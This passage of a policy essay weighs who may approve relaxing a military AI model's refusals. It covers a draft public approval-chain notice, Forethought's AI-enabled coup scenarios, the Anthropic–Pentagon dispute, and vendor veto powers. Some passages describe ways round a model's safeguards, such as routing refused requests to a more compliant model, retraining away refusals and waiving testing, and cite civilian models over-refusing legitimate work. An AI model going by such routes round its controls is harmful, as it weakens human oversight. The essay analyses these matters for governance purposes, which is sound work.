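
Without a published chain, it is hard to know whom to blame for a bad decision to relax a model's behavior. If a relaxed model helps put an innocent man on a watch list, the agency can blame the developer for changing the filter, and the developer can blame the agency for requesting the change. Under the draft notice, the deputy director would be accountable, even though a division head made the request and the developer's engineers made the change.

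*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to the decisions that AI systems make, calling for "a named person who can overrule the system" and a count of how often that person does so. It also says that military and intelligence systems carry the greatest risk of permanent harm, and that the public is least likely to find a record of them. But the named person would stop a system from doing something, while an official who approves a relaxation allows a system to do more. The paper therefore supports naming the people with power over an AI system in general, and only by extension those who can loosen its limits.

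*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes closer in the kind of record it proposes. Its chain of evidence for military AI would include who authorized a system's deployment and who authorized the command to use it. The paper also proposes a 72-hour limit for the executive's notice. Part of this would become a public record. The scheme would be non-binding, exclude defensive tools, and apply to the use of military AI. If an official loosened a filter on a system already in service, the change might not count as a new deployment.

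An agency could satisfy this demand by naming an office rather than a person. The notice would stay accurate when someone changed jobs, and it would not give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to pursue. Anyone with the power to question the agency could find out who had held the office at the time.

### Chains that end in one person

Some agencies might have very little to publish. If a single colonel handled every step, an honest notice would be about two lines long. It would still warn readers, before any misuse, that one person held all the power.

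*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest account of why this should worry people. It points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and either group may refuse. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, he would no longer need their consent. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots during tensions with a rival and requires them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

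Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would have to become far more capable before it added much to the risk of a coup. A model that summarizes intelligence reports, for example, doesn't replace the troops a coup would need. But Forethought wants rules in place before AI reaches that point, because a crisis could lead a government to deploy new systems quickly and with little scrutiny.

Several of the paper's recommendations resemble parts of the draft notice. The paper recommends spreading control over military AI among several officials, either by passing orders down the normal hierarchy or by requiring several senior officials to approve them, perhaps with a judicial veto. It also recommends that companies require several people's permission before anyone can use a model without safeguards, and that contracts let both the government and the developer veto particularly dangerous projects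 or deployments.

Forethought asks for more disclosure than the draft notice in one way and less in another. It wants developers to publish redacted model specifications even for military systems, and to give the full versions to several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties. It also wants redacted information about who uses these systems and for what purpose. The draft would let the government keep all of this secret. But Forethought does not ask anyone to publish a list of the officials who may approve a change to a specification. Its recommendation that companies be open about their safeguards against coups could support publishing one, since a rule requiring several signatures would be such a safeguard.

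A determined leader could ignore a published chain or rewrite it. Forethought responds to this kind of objection by arguing that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. It adds that removing transparency measures would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. The 30-day notice of changes would give them some time to resist. The notice would help most against a gradual expansion of one office's authority and least in a war, when a government could claim it had no time to wait.

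This reason for publication is in tension with the wish for a single responsible office. When one person decides everything, blame is easiest to assign, but abuse is also easiest. The draft tries to address both problems by making the deputy director answer for each approval while the general counsel advises, the developer can refuse, and the inspector general learns of the decision within 30 days. Someone who suspected that the deputy director had appointed a pliant general counsel would not be reassured, but would at least know from the published chain which appointments to watch.

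### When nobody is left to refuse

Secretly relaxed AI behavior can also remove a check that officials used to provide. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that government accountability rests partly on soldiers and civil servants who refuse or delay clearly unlawful orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. Once AI systems do these people's work, nobody may be left "to refuse or slow-roll" an unlawful order.

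A model that has learned to refuse some orders could take over a small part of the role played by people who refuse them. But a minister who can secretly have the refusal removed no longer has to persuade the model or a commander. A person who refuses an order also knows that someone gave it and may tell others. If an engineer removes the model's refusal before anyone gives the order, perhaps nobody will notice that the model would once have refused.

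This argument applies to only some relaxations. FitzGerald and colleagues' tests suggest that civilian models refuse a great deal of legitimate military work. Lifting those refusals would mostly make a model useful to soldiers who still decide for themselves whether to obey. The loss that Forethought fears comes from removing limits on actions a conscientious official would also refuse, when the official is no longer needed to carry them out. Yearly counts of approvals would not separate these cases, since one approval could matter more than 200 harmless ones.

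The approval chain would bring some people back into the decision. Each required signature gives someone a chance to refuse, including the advising lawyer and the developer's engineer who would make the change. The former Google DeepMind researcher's proposal extends this to other employees. Anyone assigned to a covered deployment could ask whether it complied with the company's standards. If the company answered that its leaders had overridden a finding of breach, it could not require that employee to keep working on the deployment.

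Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to make those logs federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to courts or congressional committees. Forethought also wants an organization outside government to track agency directives and purchases automatically and to file systematic freedom-of-information requests, including for decisions about deployment and use. It also mentions requiring several people to authorize the use of autonomous weapons.

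These measures would probably uncover some approval chains, but only where an agency had written one down and then released it. Forethought does not propose requiring agencies to publish them, which matters because records requests are slow and agencies can black out the answers. The Intercept had to sue before it learned that the military had wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". Forethought is unsure how much outside monitoring would achieve, and expects it to be hardest in classified work, where it may matter most.

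It also concedes that rules for government AI may slow its adoption, and favors safeguards that do little to limit what the systems can do. Publishing an existing approval chain would limit them hardly at all. Creating a chain where a colonel now decides alone would slow him down, but most of the delay would come from collecting extra signatures, not from publishing the chain.

### Rival governments as readers

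A published process might reassure foreign governments as well as citizens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rival that expects AI to give the United States an overwhelming military advantage and is tempted to attack first. The paper asks how the United States could convince this rival that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

One of their suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models and to make that commitment hard to remove. The government would adopt formal rules on how it uses AI internally. It would monitor and audit any removal of a guarantee, give as few people as possible access to models without one, and have "public processes for changing the model spec". This last proposal is closer to a published approval chain than anything in Forethought's two papers.

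Patell and Guest do not ask the government to identify the officials who may approve a change, and a public process could be a timetable or a comment period. They discuss model specifications here, not filters, standing instructions or contracts. Their intended audience is a rival state deciding whether to start a war.

The suggestion relies on what international relations scholars call tying hands, which means making a promise more believable by making it harder or more damaging to break. A government that had published its process would hurt its reputation if it changed a model in some other way, and the process would slow it down. Patell and Guest rate these consequences as "minor, but nonzero". A country with an overwhelming advantage might not care about its reputation, and a new president might not share the last one's intentions. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking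 a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. The adversary would also have trouble checking whether the promise had been kept, because anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

Some of these weaknesses matter less when the readers are citizens, because voters have more reason to punish a government for secretly letting AI spy on them than for disappointing a rival. The quick tightening of OpenAI's surveillance terms in March 2026 is good evidence that public criticism can change a military AI contract. But the critics were responding to published limits on use, which are settings, and a list of the people allowed to amend the contract would have given them much less to object to.

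### Whether the notice would be an empty form

That episode supports an objection to the proposal. A citizen who reads the draft notice learns that the deputy director may approve relaxations, but not which ones the deputy director has approved. She cannot tell a sensible decision from an outrageous one, so she has no basis for holding anyone responsible, yet the agency can claim to be transparent.

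Chan discusses a similar problem with developers' model specifications. He wants developers to publish evidence both of how their models behave and of the procedures they follow themselves. Those procedures might include protecting standing instructions from unauthorized changes and making a designated employee responsible for keeping the model to its specification. Publishing them would not reveal who may approve a departure from the specification, but that information would have similar value. Chan warns that a company might not follow its published procedures and that outsiders may lack the time or knowledge to use what they read. He also worries that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to write vaguer specifications. An agency under similar pressure might publish an empty notice stating that "appropriate officials" may approve relaxations "as required".

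A specific notice is more useful because it makes some conduct a breach of the rules. Suppose a colonel tells an aide to delete a line from a model's standing instructions. If the approval chain is unpublished, the aide has no particular reason to think the order is improper. If the draft notice is in force, he knows that only the deputy director may approve the change, so he can report the colonel to the inspector general without judging whether the deleted line was important. Chan similarly argues that an unexplained gap between the process a developer announced and the one it carried out may indicate a lack of effort.

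The notice would also help outsiders know where to look. A journalist could request the number of approvals signed by one office, which is easier to pursue than a request for every document about AI. A legislator would know whom to call to a hearing. If the yearly counts showed that an agency had approved all of its 300 requests, someone should ask whether the deputy director was reading them, although the division heads might have learned to ask only for what they could justify.

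The objection is right that the notice would not tell a citizen whether her government lets AI recommend targets. It would not help her judge the settings in force today, even if, as some supporters would answer, the power to change settings outlasts any particular setting. The notice would mainly help people who can demand more information or already have some, such as inspectors, legislators, journalists and the agency's own staff, and ordinary voters would benefit mostly through them.

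### The invented case with a published chain

In the invented case, a model refuses to rank 40 named foreigners by threat. Under the draft notice, the head of the intelligence unit's division would write to the deputy director to explain why the analysts need the ranking. The general counsel would advise on whether the ranking was lawful. If one of the developer's filters was blocking the request, the developer could refuse to change it. If the cause was a contractor's cautious line in the standing instructions, the agency's chief AI officer could delete that line without the developer, but only after the deputy director approved.

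Suppose the deputy director approved and the developer agreed. The inspector general and two committees would receive a confidential notice within 30 days, and the permission would lapse after 180 days unless the deputy director renewed it. The following January, the agency might report that staff had requested 31 relaxations and that 26 had gone ahead, after the agency refused three and the developer refused two.

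A citizen reading those figures would know which office approved the 26 relaxations and that the developer could have refused the ones that needed its help. She would not know that any of them involved ranking people by threat, that this unit existed, or that the 40 people were on a list. The 40 people would learn nothing useful either, and as foreigners living abroad they could not vote against the government that approved the ranking.

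The notice would matter more if the list later became public. If another agency detained one of the 40 by mistake and a reporter discovered that a model had ranked him near the top, the reporter could ask whether the deputy director had approved the relaxation. Either the deputy director had approved it and would have to defend the decision, or someone in the unit had broken a published rule. The agency might refuse to answer, but the inspector general and the committees could check whether they had received the confidential notice.

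## The case for leaving the decision to the government

An elected government could reject the draft notice altogether. Its own officers would decide when to relax a model, no developer could refuse a lawful request, and the government would keep the approval chain internal. Supporters argue that officials answer to voters and courts while companies do not, that military operations cannot wait for a vendor, and that existing law already limits what officials may do. Senior members of the Trump administration argued much of this in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for everything the law allows.

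### Who answers for the decision

On February 27, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces both posts. In April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the radio station WFMD.

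Trump and Hegseth made a serious argument, though they mixed it with insults. If a general misuses a model, the president can dismiss him, Congress can question him, and a court-martial may try him, but voters cannot remove a company's chief executive if he refuses a lawful request and soldiers die as a result. Companies would also set different limits, so what the army could do would depend on whose model it had bought. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to a vendor that refused to help enforce sanctions or environmental laws because its owners disliked them.

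These statements are about who should decide, and they give no reason to hide the list of officials who may approve a relaxation, so a defender of secrecy has to supply one. The best is probably that voters already know whom to blame, because the defense secretary answers for everything the department does, whichever subordinate signs the form. The department can also change an internal chain of approval overnight in a war, without revising a public notice or facing reporters' questions about why an office gained the power to approve.

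This reasoning works fairly well for failures that become public. But if nobody outside the department learns that a relaxation contributed to a failure, voters have no reason to punish the secretary for it.

### Operations that cannot wait

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, develop the case for government control into a design for military systems. They define *decision sovereignty* as a state's ability to keep control over six parts of any decision that AI supports:

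- which outputs may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models and reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses, and for which purposes staff may use it
- what the system logs
- who gives final approval for an action

A government that needs a vendor's permission to relax a model's behavior lacks full control over the fourth item. Wei and Shu argue that keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not make up for this. An officer who personally approves every strike may still be choosing only among the options that the vendor's model would produce.

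They describe several ways a vendor can gain this influence without bad intent. It can build limits into the model or the terms of service, or release an update that changes what the model will do. It can threaten to withdraw the model from an agency that has come to depend on it. The agency may be unable to find out why the model refused a request. Over time, its staff may also stop asking for things the model usually declines.

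Wei and Shu propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. State-controlled software receives each request and chooses a model for the task. The model returns an analysis but cannot act on it. The state's rules then determine whether the analysis may go further, and an authorized person decides what to do with it. The system records the model and its version, the prompts, the rules applied and any human changes. If one vendor's model is unavailable or restricted, the software can send the task to another vendor's.

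An agency could use this arrangement to get around a model's refusals without relaxing that model, by keeping a more compliant model to handle the refused requests. The draft notice covers only relaxations, so it would not apply. A good notice would therefore also have to cover the choice of model.

Wei and Shu's paper is a conceptual argument, and they have not tested the design. It also promotes a proprietary approach, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose inner workings they withhold. They want difficult cases to go to higher levels of review, which implies some approval chain, but they do not say which office may loosen the state's own rules. Under their definition, the state would still be fully sovereign if a colonel could rewrite those rules alone.

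Some evidence suggests that depending on a vendor can hinder government work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the California court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A public health agency can probably wait for such a fix, but a combat unit may have only minutes. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

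Urgency is a good reason to keep a vendor out of decisions made during an operation. It is a weaker reason when a unit can foresee its needs. For example, an intelligence office that ranks people by threat every month could request a relaxation well in advance. Urgency is also a poor reason for secrecy, because a published chain of authorization can include a faster route for emergencies, as the draft notice does.

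### The January 2026 strategy memo

Hegseth had already made speed the department's priority in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a January 9 memo. He told senior leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release.

Hegseth called for models free from usage policy constraints and ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8.

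The contract language removes written limits. The call for unconstrained models may go further and cover filters and trained refusals that exist only to enforce a vendor's policy. It could also be read more narrowly, so that a vendor could keep a refusal it added because the model performed a task badly. Hegseth did not say in either instruction who decides whether a use is lawful.

In the memo, Hegseth also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that do not come from an act of Congress. He listed obstacles including rules on data sharing, security authorization, testing, certification and contracting. The board could probably excuse a program from one of the department's own testing rules, but not from a statute.

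It is less clear whether the board could waive a rule about what an AI system may do. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not statute, and OpenAI's contract relies on it for one of its limits. Read literally, the board's authority would cover that directive. However, Hegseth was writing about procedures that slow the adoption of AI, and he may not have meant to let the board override one of the department's main rules on weapons at a monthly meeting.

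Emil Michael, the under secretary who had to set up the board, also negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI. His office was therefore bargaining over the vendors' limits and creating the body that could waive the department's own limits.

The memo discloses at most part of an approval chain. Readers learn that a board can grant waivers and which office had to create it, but not who sits on the board, who may apply to it, whether it must tell anyone about a waiver, or when a waiver ends. There is no chain for limits set by vendors, because Hegseth wanted to remove those limits before anyone needed an exception.

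The same memo sets out a much more complete chain of authority for access to military data. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office may request data from any part of the department. An office that refuses must justify itself to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days, and the under secretary either resolves the matter or sends it to the deputy secretary. Hegseth put other material in classified annexes but left this chain in the main text, where anyone can read it, so he evidently saw little danger in revealing it. A similar paragraph about who can authorize relaxed AI behavior would probably be no more dangerous.

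### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo's demand for any lawful use conflicted with terms the department had accepted for some time. When Anthropic won its prototype agreement in July 2025, it already had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department had granted after 18 months of vetting. According to the California court, by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

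In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

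The two sides later disagreed about how much authority Anthropic had claimed over exceptions to these prohibitions. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Explaining this in a court declaration three weeks later, he said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Amodei had said in a public statement in February that the department makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

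Michael's account of the meeting is one side's recollection, written during a lawsuit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But Michael and Amodei could both have been telling the truth. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to make its prohibitions more flexible, and an exception that requires a phone call gives the company a decision to make during an operation. A flat ban would have limited the department more but given Anthropic no such role.

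Michael was also worried that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the inquiry to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the inquiry made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

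Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both allowed a transition period of up to six months.

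On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Hegseth relied on two laws, which is why the courts could later reach opposite results. A 2010 law protects sensitive military systems against sabotage by an adversary, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. On March 9, Anthropic sued over the 2010 law in a federal court in California and over the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington.

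The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk and that the government should have heard the company's side before acting. The government had appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

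The Washington court ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25. Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the department, whatever their motives. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

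Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

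Neither court gave Anthropic any authority over exceptions. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendor, so even under her ruling it could buy a model from a company that asked for no say. If the Washington ruling stands, a developer that insists on a limit may lose far more than the contract. But the judges were reviewing how the department had treated a vendor, and did not have to consider which department officials should approve a relaxation or whether the public should know.

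### Who decides what is lawful

Supporters of government control can reply that the important limits come from law, not from Anthropic. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act bind officials whatever a contract says. On this view, a relaxation only lets a model do what the law already allows a person to do.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) objects that someone has to decide what the law allows. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If a vendor thinks the government has misread the law, an ordinary federal contract usually requires it to keep working and seek money later. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able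 to end the contract, but by then the disputed use will have happened.

Tillipman also points to the wording of OpenAI's contract, which prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign network, and the model also profiles Americans who have contacted its members. Whether this is intentional surveillance may depend on how the department describes the task. A developer with no right to refuse could do little if it disagreed with that description.

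The best reply is that officials always have to interpret the law before they act. Police officers do so before a search, as do commanders and their lawyers before a strike. Courts review some of those decisions afterwards. A software company usually knows less about the facts and has no public duty to get the law right. Tillipman also wants Congress and the courts, not vendors, to settle these questions. A supporter of government control could agree that Congress should update any law that AI has made obsolete.

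This is a good answer to the claim that developers should interpret the law, but a weaker one to the worry that nobody will check the government's interpretation. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which shows that a court can restrain the department quickly. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. A person wrongly flagged by a secretly relaxed model would probably not know there was anything to challenge. Judges may also hesitate in wartime. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation in April, it said it did not want to manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Clearinghouse.

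Existing law also does not address Amodei's main objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons, which was that it would make mistakes. A use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it. The department guards against such mistakes by testing each new Claude model before approving it for operations. But the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive internal testing rules, and the strategy memo does not require the board to tell anyone outside the department when it does.

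### The invented case under government control

In the invented case, the unit that wants to rank 40 foreigners by threat would ask a superior officer, who would consult the unit's lawyers and approve. Nobody would need the developer's permission. The analysts might have their ranking by evening even if the model refused at first. If a line in the standing instructions was blocking the request, a contractor could delete it that afternoon. If the developer had trained the model to refuse, the unit could send the reports to another vendor's model, as Wei and Shu's design would allow.

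Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have stopped them, because the 40 people are not Americans and analysts would read the ranking before anyone acted on it. The result might differ if the unit later gave the model the records of thousands of Americans, which Anthropic would probably call mass surveillance. Under government control, the unit's lawyers would decide whether that was lawful, and the developer might never hear about it.

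The public would learn nothing about the original ranking or who had approved it. If the list led to a mistaken detention, an inspector general could trace the approval, provided the unit had kept a record. The defense secretary would have to answer for the mistake if it reached the newspapers.

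## The case for a developer veto

Under government control, everyone who could have stopped the ranking works for the same defense secretary. A developer veto would add a party that the secretary cannot dismiss or transfer. An official who wanted a model to do something improper would have to persuade or deceive an outside company, and either attempt would leave witnesses outside his authority.

The developer also knows things about the model that an agency's lawyers don't. In a January 2026 email to the Defense Department, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the department's expertise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the email in its August ruling. A general counsel can decide whether ranking people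 by threat is lawful, but may not know how often the model confuses two men with the same name.

The developer is not fully independent, because the agency pays it. This is one reason the public should know whether the developer has a veto. If a company has claimed the right to refuse relaxations, its customers and employees can blame it for one it allowed, so it has some reason to scrutinize requests from an agency it wants to please. The public should not take comfort from the published principles of a company without that right.

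### Four kinds of veto

*Veto* can mean several powers. A contract or published notice may require the developer's *consent before a change*. The developer may *control the safety stack*, so nobody can lift a filter without its engineers. It may *refuse to build a special model*, as OpenAI says it did when the department proposed one with "minimal refusal rates". It may also *end the contract*.

Where the model runs and what the developer can see determine what each power can stop. In the table, an isolated network is one the developer cannot reach after delivery. An integrator is a contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, that builds the model into a larger system for the agency.

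| Kind of veto | In the developer's cloud | On an isolated network | Through an integrator | Where the developer has no usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before a change | Stops changes that need the developer's work; staff could still rewrite standing instructions | Stops only the changes that staff ask about | May bind the integrator but not the agency | The developer can refuse, but cannot tell whether staff went ahead anyway |
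| Control of the safety stack | Stops anyone else from lifting a filter | Stops little once the agency runs the filters | Depends on who runs the filters | Filters still block single requests, but the developer cannot spot patterns |
| Refusal to build a special model | Stops new training | Stops new training, unless the agency can retrain the model itself | The same, but the integrator may offer a rival's model | Works as usual, because the decision comes before any use |
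| Ending the contract | Cuts off access | Stops new versions; the old copy may keep running | Stops supply to the integrator, which may have other models | The developer may never learn of the breach that would justify it |

Cloud hosting gives the developer the most power. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If OpenAI refused a request to lift a filter, it could check the next day that the filter was still on.

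A veto is weaker when the developer cannot see usage data. A filter can check each request as it arrives without storing anything, but some prohibited uses show up only across many requests. For example, 10,000 queries about Americans' travel may amount to mass surveillance even if each one looks like ordinary work. A developer that cannot read the records might agree to a relaxation for use on 40 people and never learn that the unit had used it on 4,000.

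A developer in that position may have to ask the integrator what is going on, which is itself risky. The department counted one such inquiry against Anthropic when it labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro operation. The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive who asked was worried about the model's reliability, the law or something else.

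### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The best evidence on technical control comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. According to AI News, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, declared in March 2026 that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to alter it during military operations.

Lin's ruling in the California case summarizes his explanation. Anthropic hands a finished, fixed model to the department or to a main contractor. Nobody can update it like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Before the new model goes into service, the department and the cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

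Ramasamy had an interest in giving this account, since the department had suggested that his company might sabotage a military operation. But he gave it in a sworn declaration, and the government, which had access to the systems, offered no evidence against it. By August the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was therefore, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit", which meant Anthropic could object to a prohibited use if it heard about one but could not prevent it.

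The appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion without relying on the fear of a kill switch. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting that fear aside and considering the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In September the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber".

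A developer in Anthropic's position thus has almost no power over the model in service and cannot take back a relaxation it has already delivered. It has a good deal of power over the next version and can leave that relaxation out. The department would soon notice the omission, because it wants new models within 30 days of their release. A new version could also include refusals that nobody in the department had agreed to. Testing would probably catch a model that refused half of all targeting questions, but might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

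The department has tried to depend less on its suppliers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide that helps contracting officers obtain the intellectual property rights to modify military AI systems "with or without" the contractors' participation. An agency with those rights, the model's files and people able to retrain it could build the special model that the developer had refused to build.

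### The price of refusing

A developer may also have a veto that is too risky to use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, explains how broadly the D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law on supply-chain risks. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that, under that reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce its own restrictions would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if the department found those restrictions unreasonable.

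CCIA represents companies that want a narrower law, but its worry seems justified. If the ruling stands, the strongest technical veto, control of the safety stack, could also be the riskiest to use, because a developer with that control operates part of the product every day. Declining at the outset to build a special model may be safer, since the developer has then supplied nothing to manipulate.

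Publishing the approval chain might give developers some protection. If the department had announced that a developer may refuse to change its filters, it would have trouble describing a refusal as a threat to national security. It could still withdraw the notice, but the draft notice in the case for publication would require it to wait 30 days.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has claimed a veto more openly than its competitors, but outsiders have not been able to check the claim. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the company had not released the contract or explained what its safety stack was. Katrina Mulligan, its national security chief, promised a fuller account of the terms but later told a critic that she did not feel obligated to share contract language. CNBC reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that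 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department used the contract.

Altman's remark is compatible with OpenAI's claim if Hegseth decides what to use the models for and OpenAI decides which filters to run. The two statements would conflict if a filter blocked something Hegseth had decided to do. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon, and that only releasing the contract would clear up the confusion. A published approval chain could settle this point with one line stating whether the developer may refuse to change its filters.

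Public claims do seem to attract blame. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI's deal led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and that Altman apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". Google later accepted terms that appear weaker. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might undermine its assurances. Google's deal still drew less scrutiny, and a Google researcher told Nolan that many employees had not heard of it.

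The comparison is rough, because OpenAI signed on the same day the government turned against its competitor. Still, an executive who watched both episodes might conclude that claiming nothing is safer. If the government published the authorization chain for every supplier, a company that had given up its veto could not avoid criticism by staying quiet about it.

### Alex Turner's framework for Google

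A company with a veto also has to decide when to use it, and its sales staff may not want it used. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who publicly criticized Google's terms, designed a procedure for making that decision. His framework is a set of company rules under which a seven-member body reviews government contracts against standards on the use of force and profiling. The draft notice takes its yearly counts from these rules.

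At least four of the body's members would come from AI research teams and two from teams that work on government contracts. One would come from outside AI research, such as a lawyer who knows the law of war. Members from the contract teams would recuse themselves when their own team's deals came up. Two or three members would have top-secret clearances, but most would have no clearance, so that secrecy rules could not compromise the whole body's independence.

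Before Google signed a contract that might breach a standard, the body would have ten working days to review it and could take up to ten more. If it raised no objection in that time, the contract could go ahead. If it found a breach, it would tell the chief scientist within two working days. The company's leaders could override the finding. If six of the body's seven members still disagreed, or five in a case about the use of force, those members could take the matter to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act.

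Turner made one exception to the rule that the body only advises. Nobody could remove the company's monitoring, usage records, classifiers or power to suspend a customer without the body's approval. The body would have a veto over changes that left the company unable to see what a customer was doing, but would only advise on ordinary changes to refusals and filters.

The hosting rules serve the same purpose. Work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run where Google could monitor it and suspend service within 72 hours. Isolated networks could receive only narrow models for jobs such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible. The licenses for these models would expire after a year. Integrators would have to accept the same limits and pass them on to their subcontractors.

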